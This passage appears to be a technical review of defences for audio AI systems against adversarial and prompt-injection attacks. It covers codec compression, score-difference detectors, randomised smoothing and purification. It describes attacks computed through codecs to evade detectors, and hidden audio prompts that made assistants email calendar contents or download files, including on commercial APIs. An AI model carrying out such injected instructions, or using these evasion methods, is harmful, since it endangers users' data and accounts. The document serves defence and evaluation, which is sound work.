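A speaker-verification system outputs a score s for how closely a recording matches an enrolled voice, so the comparison is simpler. *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification* describes a detector that passes the recording through a neural codec, computes a second score s′, and raises an alarm if |s − s′| is too large.

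The operator can set the threshold using only genuine recordings, by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate and finding the difference between outputs that this share of the recordings exceeds. The table gives detection rates for white-box attacks designed without accounting for the codec, at the middle of three perturbation limits, for some of the 15 codec versions tested.

| Codec | Bitrate | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
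|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAC, 16 kHz | 6 kbps | 99.0% | 97.9% | about 95% |
| DAC, 24 kHz | 24 kbps | 98.1% | 97.2% | 95.8% |
| FunCodec, best version | 16 kbps | 98.1% | 96.3% | 92.4% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 4 kbps | 92.8% | 86.7% | 76.0% |
| AudioDec | 6.4 kbps | 82.4% | 71.1% | 53.3% |
| EnCodec | 1.5 kbps | 48.5% | 31.8% | 14.9% |

EnCodec probably came last more because of its bitrate than its design. At 1.5 kbps, the lowest bitrate in the test, it changed the scores of genuine speakers so much that they overlapped with those of the attacks. In an earlier result listed in the same paper, EnCodec detected 90.7% of somewhat louder attacks with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, but the paper doesn't give the bitrate.

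A detector can use lighter compression than a filter because it only needs the score to change, while a filter has to restore the right answer. DAC at 24 kbps, with all 32 codebooks, detected nearly 96% of attacks at the strictest setting, whereas the best filters in Prescott and colleagues' unaware tests usually had four to eight codebooks. When the 6 kbps version of DAC was used as a filter in the detection experiment, the system's error rate under attack was still 29%, compared with 91% without a codec and about 3% for genuine recordings.

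These figures are weak evidence of how well detection works against an attacker who plans for the codec. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (2021), an earlier study that rebuilt speech with a neural network, left attackers who know the method to future work. The study of neural codecs did not test them either. Prescott and colleagues later used their smoothed quantiser to show that useful gradients through a neural codec exist.

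### Models that answer in their own words

An audio language model can answer the same clean recording in different words each time. Two answers may share few characters but mean the same thing, so a detector based on character distance would raise frequent false alarms.

*JailGuard* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) detects attacks on models that take text and images. It makes several altered versions of the input, sends each to the model, and measures how far the answers differ in meaning. This requires running the model once for every version.

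*WaveGuard*'s processing worked poorly on audio language models in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026), where the attack disguises its changes as reverberation. Character distance did not apply, so the researchers compared the model's scores for possible next words before and after processing. Rounding, resampling, filtering and linear prediction each gave an AUC below 0.6, little better than guessing. The researchers suggest that the processing did not remove reverberation-like changes and that the scores were unstable. Hiding some of the model's audio tokens, the units into which it divides the sound, gave an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85. None of these comparisons used MP3, AAC, Opus or a neural codec.

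A detector in the same study that measured the model's attention to the audio and to the user's request worked better, catching 93% of attacks with 98% precision. When the attacker deliberately shifted attention less, detection fell to 69% and the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points.

Other recent detectors also examine the model's internal signals instead of comparing answers. *AEGIS* (2026) trains its detector on two collections of attacks and tests it on a third, which is harder than testing it on familiar attacks. It also measures how often six models refuse harmless requests.

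Codecs can also cause errors in detectors that do not use them. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to detect attacks on Qwen2-Audio from the flatness of the spectrum. The AUC was 1.00 when the ordinary clips were clean speech, but fell to 0.57 when those clips had added noise or had been compressed with MP3 or Opus at 64 kbps. Classifiers trained on examples of the attack kept an AUC of at least 0.999, whether they used the model's internal signals or simple features of the sound. The test used 50 prompts and one family of attacks, so these classifiers may recognise only that family. The results still show that testing a detector only on clean recordings can greatly overstate how well it would work on ordinary calls and uploads.

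### Attacks that give the same output twice

If a perturbation survives the codec, the clip produces the attacker's output both before and after compression. The distance between the two outputs is then zero, so the detector does not flag the clip. The table compares a detector with a filter that uses the same codec.

| Clip as received | Compressed copy | Filter | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's output | Different output | Blocks the attacker's output | Alarm |
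| Attacker's output | Attacker's output | Attack succeeds | No alarm |
| Correct output | Attacker's output | Attack succeeds | Alarm |
| Correct output | Wrong output because of the codec | User gets the wrong output | False alarm |

The detector is therefore harder to evade than the filter, because it also catches perturbations that work only after compression. But an attack computed through the codec is designed to produce the outcome in the second row.

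Roh and colleagues write that their latent attack bypasses codec-based defences, including *WaveGuard*, by construction, but they did not run a detector. Judging by their success rates, one would probably catch many of the attacks in some settings. Of 50 attacks on Qwen2-Audio with banking speech, 44 worked without compression but only five after Opus at 16 kbps, so a comparison at that bitrate would have found changed answers in at least 39 cases. At 64 kbps, 40 attacks still worked, and most would have gone undetected. An operator can use a harsher codec for the comparison than the one on the call, but the answers to more ordinary recordings will then change too, and an attacker who learns which codec it is can optimise the attack through it.

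An attack can also escape detection when the codec removes it completely. If the speaker says "turn the lights off now" and the attacker makes the recogniser output "turn the lights on now", the transcripts before and after compression differ by only two character edits. Those edits reverse the command, but the character distance is 0.09, below every threshold that Hussain and colleagues used.

### How many alarms are real

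Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and raises an alarm on 1% of ordinary clips, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million inputs, 100 are attacks and 95 of them raise an alarm. The other 999,900 inputs produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, about 0.9%, are real.

In general, with a share p of attacks, a detection rate R and a false-alarm rate F,

share of alarms that are real = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

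When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false-alarm rate (F) than on the detection rate (R). Catching every attack would raise that share only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while cutting false alarms to 0.1% of ordinary clips would raise it to 8.7%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one ordinary clip in 10,500.

Precision measured on equal numbers of attacks and ordinary clips is misleading for a real service. Rajaratnam and colleagues' two-vote rule had a precision of 93.5% in their test, but if one input in 10,000 were an attack, only about one in 700 of its alarms would be real.

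Small tests cannot establish that a false-alarm rate is low enough. Hussain and colleagues report that all five methods caught most targeted attacks designed without knowledge of the detector, with no false alarms, but they tested only 100 ordinary clips. A detector that flagged 3% of ordinary clips would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 100. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, an operator would need about 30,000 ordinary recordings with no false alarms. Those recordings would have to resemble the service's own traffic, including noisy and already compressed calls.

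## Using compression as one safety measure in a deployed system

An attacker can look up the codec that a call or upload passes through, but an operator can add a second codec just before the model, choose its settings and change them at any time.

### The codec in the channel

The protection a service gets from compression is limited by the least compressed input it accepts. In a browser call, the caller's device encodes the audio, so an attacker who makes the call has some control over how much the codec discards, for example by requesting a high Opus bitrate or G.711. If the service also accepts uploads, the attacker can upload a WAV file instead.

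An attacker who plants altered sound in a song or a meeting has less control over the encoding, because other people's devices do it. The attacker can still prepare for a range of bitrates, as Roh and colleagues did for Opus.

Some attacks need no perturbation. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* describes earlier attacks in which a voice reads out a text prompt written to get past a model's safety training. The spoken prompt survives compression by any codec that keeps speech intelligible.

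### A codec that the operator adds

An operator can set an added codec to a lower bitrate than people would tolerate on a call, because only the model receives its output, as long as the model still works on noisy recordings. Keeping the setting secret slows attackers down, but an attacker who can send many clips can learn from the ones that succeed.

Choosing the compression setting at random for each clip forces the attacker to find a perturbation that works at several settings, which usually has to be louder. But it also gives weaker perturbations a chance on every attempt. If an operator picks one of five settings at random and a clip works at only one of them, each attempt has a one in five chance of success, and an attacker who tries 20 times has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The same clip would never work against a service that always used one of the other four settings,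 although an attacker who knew that setting would have designed the clip for it. Each setting in the mix therefore has to be good at blocking attacks on its own.

Roh and colleagues name random preprocessing, adversarial training, and detection with a codec of a different design as promising defences against their latent attack. They leave testing all three to future work.

Judging by the experiments in earlier sections, the two kinds of codec are likely to hinder the following attackers.

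| Attacker | Codec in the channel | Codec the operator adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses a clip with a barely sufficient perturbation, made without a codec | Often fails on calls, often works in high-quality uploads | Usually fails at a low bitrate |
| Ignores the codec but uses a strong perturbation | Mostly works | Mostly works |
| Has the model and computes the attack through the codec | Often works at 64 kbps and above, less often on low-bitrate calls | Needs a louder perturbation, and success depends on the gradient |
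| Speaks the harmful request aloud | Works as well as without a codec | Works as well as without a codec, unless the codec garbles all speech |

### How to test the defence

A useful test measures how much the codec worsens the system's performance for ordinary users and how much harder it makes an attack. It should include the following.

1. Measure accuracy without any attack, separately for each accent, type of noise and kind of microphone that the service has to handle. An average can hide a codec that works well for most callers and badly for a minority. For a voice agent, also measure whether it still takes turns at the right moments.

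2. Add random noise with the same limit on each sample as the attack. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, the revised version of their study of neural codecs, found that noise at their largest limit raised Whisper's word error rate only from 5.3% to 6.1%. Adversarial changes within the same limit raised it to 95.5%. Without this comparison, an operator could mistake errors that any noise would cause for the effect of an attack.

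3. Run attacks that ignore the codec. They show how well it protects against careless attackers, and they set a minimum for the adaptive attacks, which should do at least as much damage.

4. Compute attacks through the exact codec, including its version, bitrate and delay, with more than one way of estimating the gradient. Count a clip as broken if any of the attacks breaks it, since two attacks that each break 30% of the clips may together break up to 60%. Prescott and colleagues used one fixed schedule for tightening their smoothed quantiser and say that their results are not a worst case, so an operator should tune that attack to the codec in use.

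5. Keep some codecs, bitrates and attacks out of the tuning. An operator who tries many settings on one set of attacks and keeps the best will overestimate how well it works on others. The bitrate of a real call also changes.

6. Run every attack on uncompressed sound as well. If an attack fails there too, the codec did not stop it.

7. For untargeted attacks, count only the recordings that the system handled correctly before the attack. Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SOUNDBREAK*, define success this way for attacks on models that combine sound, video and text. Otherwise, mistakes that the system makes anyway count as successful attacks.

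8. Measure the SNR of the successful attacks and have people listen to them. An attacker with no limit on loudness can usually succeed eventually, so the useful result is how loud the perturbation has to be.

### Twenty attempts

Suppose compression cuts an attack's success rate to 10% per attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the attacker succeeds at least once in 88% of cases. For a success rate p and n attempts, the chance of at least one success is

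1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To keep the chance of at least one successful attack below 10% over 20 attempts, the operator would need to hold the attacker's success rate to about 0.5% per attempt. Blocking a caller after three failures would reduce the chance from 88% to 27%, but the operator would have to recognise the failures, and a failed attack may look like a request that the system misheard. An attacker can also make many attempts at once, for example by playing a song with an altered passage to 20 voice assistants.

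Real attempts are often not independent. Roh and colleagues' attack on Qwen2-Audio with banking speech worked on five of 50 clips (10%) through Opus at 16 kbps. If the system always gives the same answer to the same file, an attacker who sends one randomly chosen clip 20 times still has only a 10% chance of success. Sending 20 different clips raises the chance to 93%. An attacker with a copy of the model and codec could test all 50 clips beforehand and send one that works, so even a limit of one attempt would not help.

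Audio language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same clip can fail on one attempt and work on the next, as in Sadasivan and colleagues' test of EnCodec at 24 kbps.

### Voting over noisy copies

In two of the earlier comparisons, added noise stopped more attacks than compression did. Randomised smoothing develops this idea by adding fresh noise to several copies of the input, running the model on each and taking a vote. For a classifier f, the output is the class k that maximises

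P(f(x + v) = k),

where v is random noise. If the perturbation is much smaller than the noise, the noisy copies of the altered clip are statistically almost the same as those of the original, so the vote rarely changes.

Voting on whole transcripts does not work. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that 100 noisy copies of a sentence typically gave 100 different transcripts, so they aligned the transcripts of 16 copies and voted on each word. Because noise also causes errors, they either trained the recogniser on noisy speech or placed a noise-reduction filter in front of an unmodified one.

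The test used DeepSpeech2, another neural speech recogniser, and Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack. The table shows the loss of accuracy on ordinary speech and the SNR of the attack's perturbations.

| Defence | Word error rate, ordinary speech | SNR of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 dB |
| MP3 | 9% | 16 dB |
| Lower noise, recogniser trained on noise | 11% | 14 dB |
| Lower noise, filter only | 17% | 10 dB |
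| Higher noise, recogniser trained on noise | 14% | 8 dB |
| Higher noise, filter only | 31% | 5 dB |

None of the defences blocked the attack. In every row, the transcripts had a word error rate of at most 8% when measured against the attacker's target. The loudness of the perturbation did change.

MP3 did better in this comparison than its reputation suggests. The attacker had to make the perturbation 11 decibels louder, and the recogniser made only one extra error per 100 words. With the lower noise level and a retrained recogniser, the perturbation had to be only 2 decibels louder than with MP3, and the recogniser made two more errors per 100 words. The higher noise level is a stronger defence, but it requires retraining and 16 runs of the recogniser for each recording. MP3 helped less against an untargeted attack. The word error rate reached 100% at an SNR of 25 decibels without a defence,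 20 decibels with MP3 and 10 to 15 decibels with smoothing.

Smoothing also provides a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that a noisy copy meets some limit on the word error rate with probability p. Olivier and Raj prove that it will still do so more than half the time after any perturbation with ‖δ‖ < R, where

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If p is 99%, R is 2.33σ. A ten-second clip has 160,000 samples, so the noise has a total size of about 400σ. The guarantee therefore covers only perturbations at least 45 decibels quieter than the noise. At the higher noise level, speech is about 9 decibels louder than the noise, so a perturbation must have an SNR of at least about 54 decibels to be covered. The perturbations that fooled the undefended recogniser had an SNR of 27 decibels, which makes their amplitude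 more than 20 times the largest the guarantee covers. Olivier and Raj note that checking the guarantee for a clip takes thousands of runs of the recogniser.

### A voice agent with a codec inside it

Some voice agents take a neural codec's output as their input. Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time, receives the user's voice as codebook entries selected by its codec, Mimi. In *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) attacked an agent of this type. The agent's codec ran at 1.1 kbps, so every attack went through far heavier compression than audio in an ordinary call.

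Perturbations limited to the masking threshold still made the agent give the attacker's chosen response in 91.7% of attempts. The attacker had access to the model and the codec and could compute gradients through both. A very low bitrate gives little protection against such an attacker, because the model has learned to rely on the detail that the codec keeps, and the attacker can change that detail.

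Shamsaie and Modarressi compared several defences and recomputed the attack for each one. The "noise-removal network" is Demucs, a neural network that cleans up speech before it reaches the agent. UTMOS is an automatic estimate of how natural the agent's speech sounds, and higher scores are better.

| Defence | Attacker's response produced | Word error rate without attack | UTMOS without attack |
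|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 7.4% | 3.91 |
| Noise-removal network | 53.7% | 7.9% | 3.84 |
| Training with random noise | 41.5% | 8.3% | 3.78 |
| Randomised smoothing of the input | 28.9% | 9.8% | 3.62 |
| Adversarial training | 19.4% | 8.9% | 3.70 |
| PALS | 8.3% | 7.7% | 3.82 |

Smoothing also disrupted the timing of turns in the conversation. The turn-taking score fell from 0.71 to 0.65, while the other defences kept it at 0.69 or above. Testers who checked only transcripts would have missed this drop.

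Shamsaie and Modarressi's PALS method adds noise only during training and penalises the agent when the noise changes its answers. Some of the noise goes into the waveform, in proportion to the masking threshold. The rest goes into the codec's latent, mostly in the directions in which ordinary speech varies around each codebook entry. Training takes about 1.4 times as long as usual, compared with 3.4 times for adversarial training, and the finished agent runs at its normal speed.

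The low success rate needs independent checking. Shamsaie and Modarressi computed every attack with the straight-through estimate for the quantiser, and Prescott and colleagues' smoothed quantiser might give a stronger attack. They also kept the perturbations within the masking threshold, so the figures do not apply to louder attacks such as Roh and colleagues'. The comparison did not include an added codec, so it does not show whether compression would improve on any of these defences.

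Adversarial training also often makes a model robust mainly to the kinds of attack used in training, according to the discussion of earlier defences in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026). An operator who rents a model from another company cannot do either kind of training.

### Regenerating the sound

An operator who cannot retrain the model can try to clean its input. *De-AntiFake* (2025) divides the methods for doing this into transformations (such as filtering and compression) and reconstruction by a generative model. It calls the transformations easy to use but ineffective.

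Reconstruction often uses a diffusion model, which is trained to recover sound from noise in many small steps. The operator adds noise to the recording to cover the perturbation, and the model then removes the noise. Too little noise leaves some of the perturbation in place, while too much obscures the words, so the model may reconstruct them incorrectly. Most such systems add the same amount to every recording, but the method in the 2026 paper on deepfake detection adjusts the amount according to how the detector responds to each clip.

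*De-AntiFake* reports that diffusion-based purification achieved the best results of its time on recognising spoken commands, but that most purification methods target classification tasks. A command recogniser chooses from a short list, so it can tolerate small errors in the regenerated speech, whereas an audio language model may need every name and number to be right.

An attacker can also compute gradients through the purifier, since it is another network. In Shamsaie and Modarressi's test, more than half the attacks still worked despite the noise-removal network, Demucs, when the attacker accounted for it. Demucs is not a diffusion model, so this is only indirect evidence about diffusion purifiers, but any purifier needs the same adaptive test as a codec.

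The survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes other defences that need no retraining. One adds a signal to selected frequency bands to activate the model's own safety features. Another changes the model's internal values to move its answers towards refusal, which requires access to those values. These methods aim to prevent harmful answers, so they might not stop an attack that makes a banking agent confirm a transfer, because the confirmation itself is a harmless sentence.

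### Limits on what a spoken request can trigger

Restricting an agent's actions limits the damage when an attack gets through. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models* describes an attack in which a perturbation hidden in a recording that a user gives to an assistant, such as a meeting to summarise, makes the assistant carry out the attacker's instruction instead of the user's.

In one test, the attacker tried to make three models read the user's calendar and email its contents to an outside address. This worked in 95% of attempts on Ultravox, 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Voxtral-Mini. Voxtral-Mini's rate was lower largely because it tended to ask the user to confirm before sending the email. Getting it to download a file worked much more often, in 89% to 95% of attempts.

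Ordinary software outside the model should enforce such confirmations, because an attack that controls the model's output may also suppress the confirmation request. A tap on a screen is safer than a spoken "yes", which an altered recording could contain. The request should also show the recipient or amount from the pending action itself, not from the model's description of it.

Confirmation does not help when the caller is the attacker, as in Roh and colleagues' banking scenario. In that case, the bank's software has to check the caller's identity and the account's limits before it moves any money, regardless of the model's output.

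Defenses that relied on the model itself worked poorly in the hijacking study. Adding a warning and examples of injected instructions to Voxtral-Mini's prompt lowered the success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of attack. Prompting the model to check its own answers caught 28% of attacks and flagged 4% of ordinary answers.

Attackers can also use open models to prepare attacks on commercial services. The researchers took only clips that had worked on local copies of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini and sent them to agents from Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI. The agents misused a tool in 58% of attempts on Microsoft's version of Phi-4-Multimodal and 65% on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini. The rate was 41% on the larger Voxtral-Small, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. These results are a laboratory demonstration, not a record of harm to users. The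 researchers ran the tests themselves through the services' APIs, used placeholder addresses and reported the weaknesses to both companies.

Compression and limits on actions can reinforce each other. Suppose that compression lets 10% of attempts through and a separate confirmation step stops 95% of those. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of attempts succeed, and the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts falls from 88% with compression alone to just under 10%.
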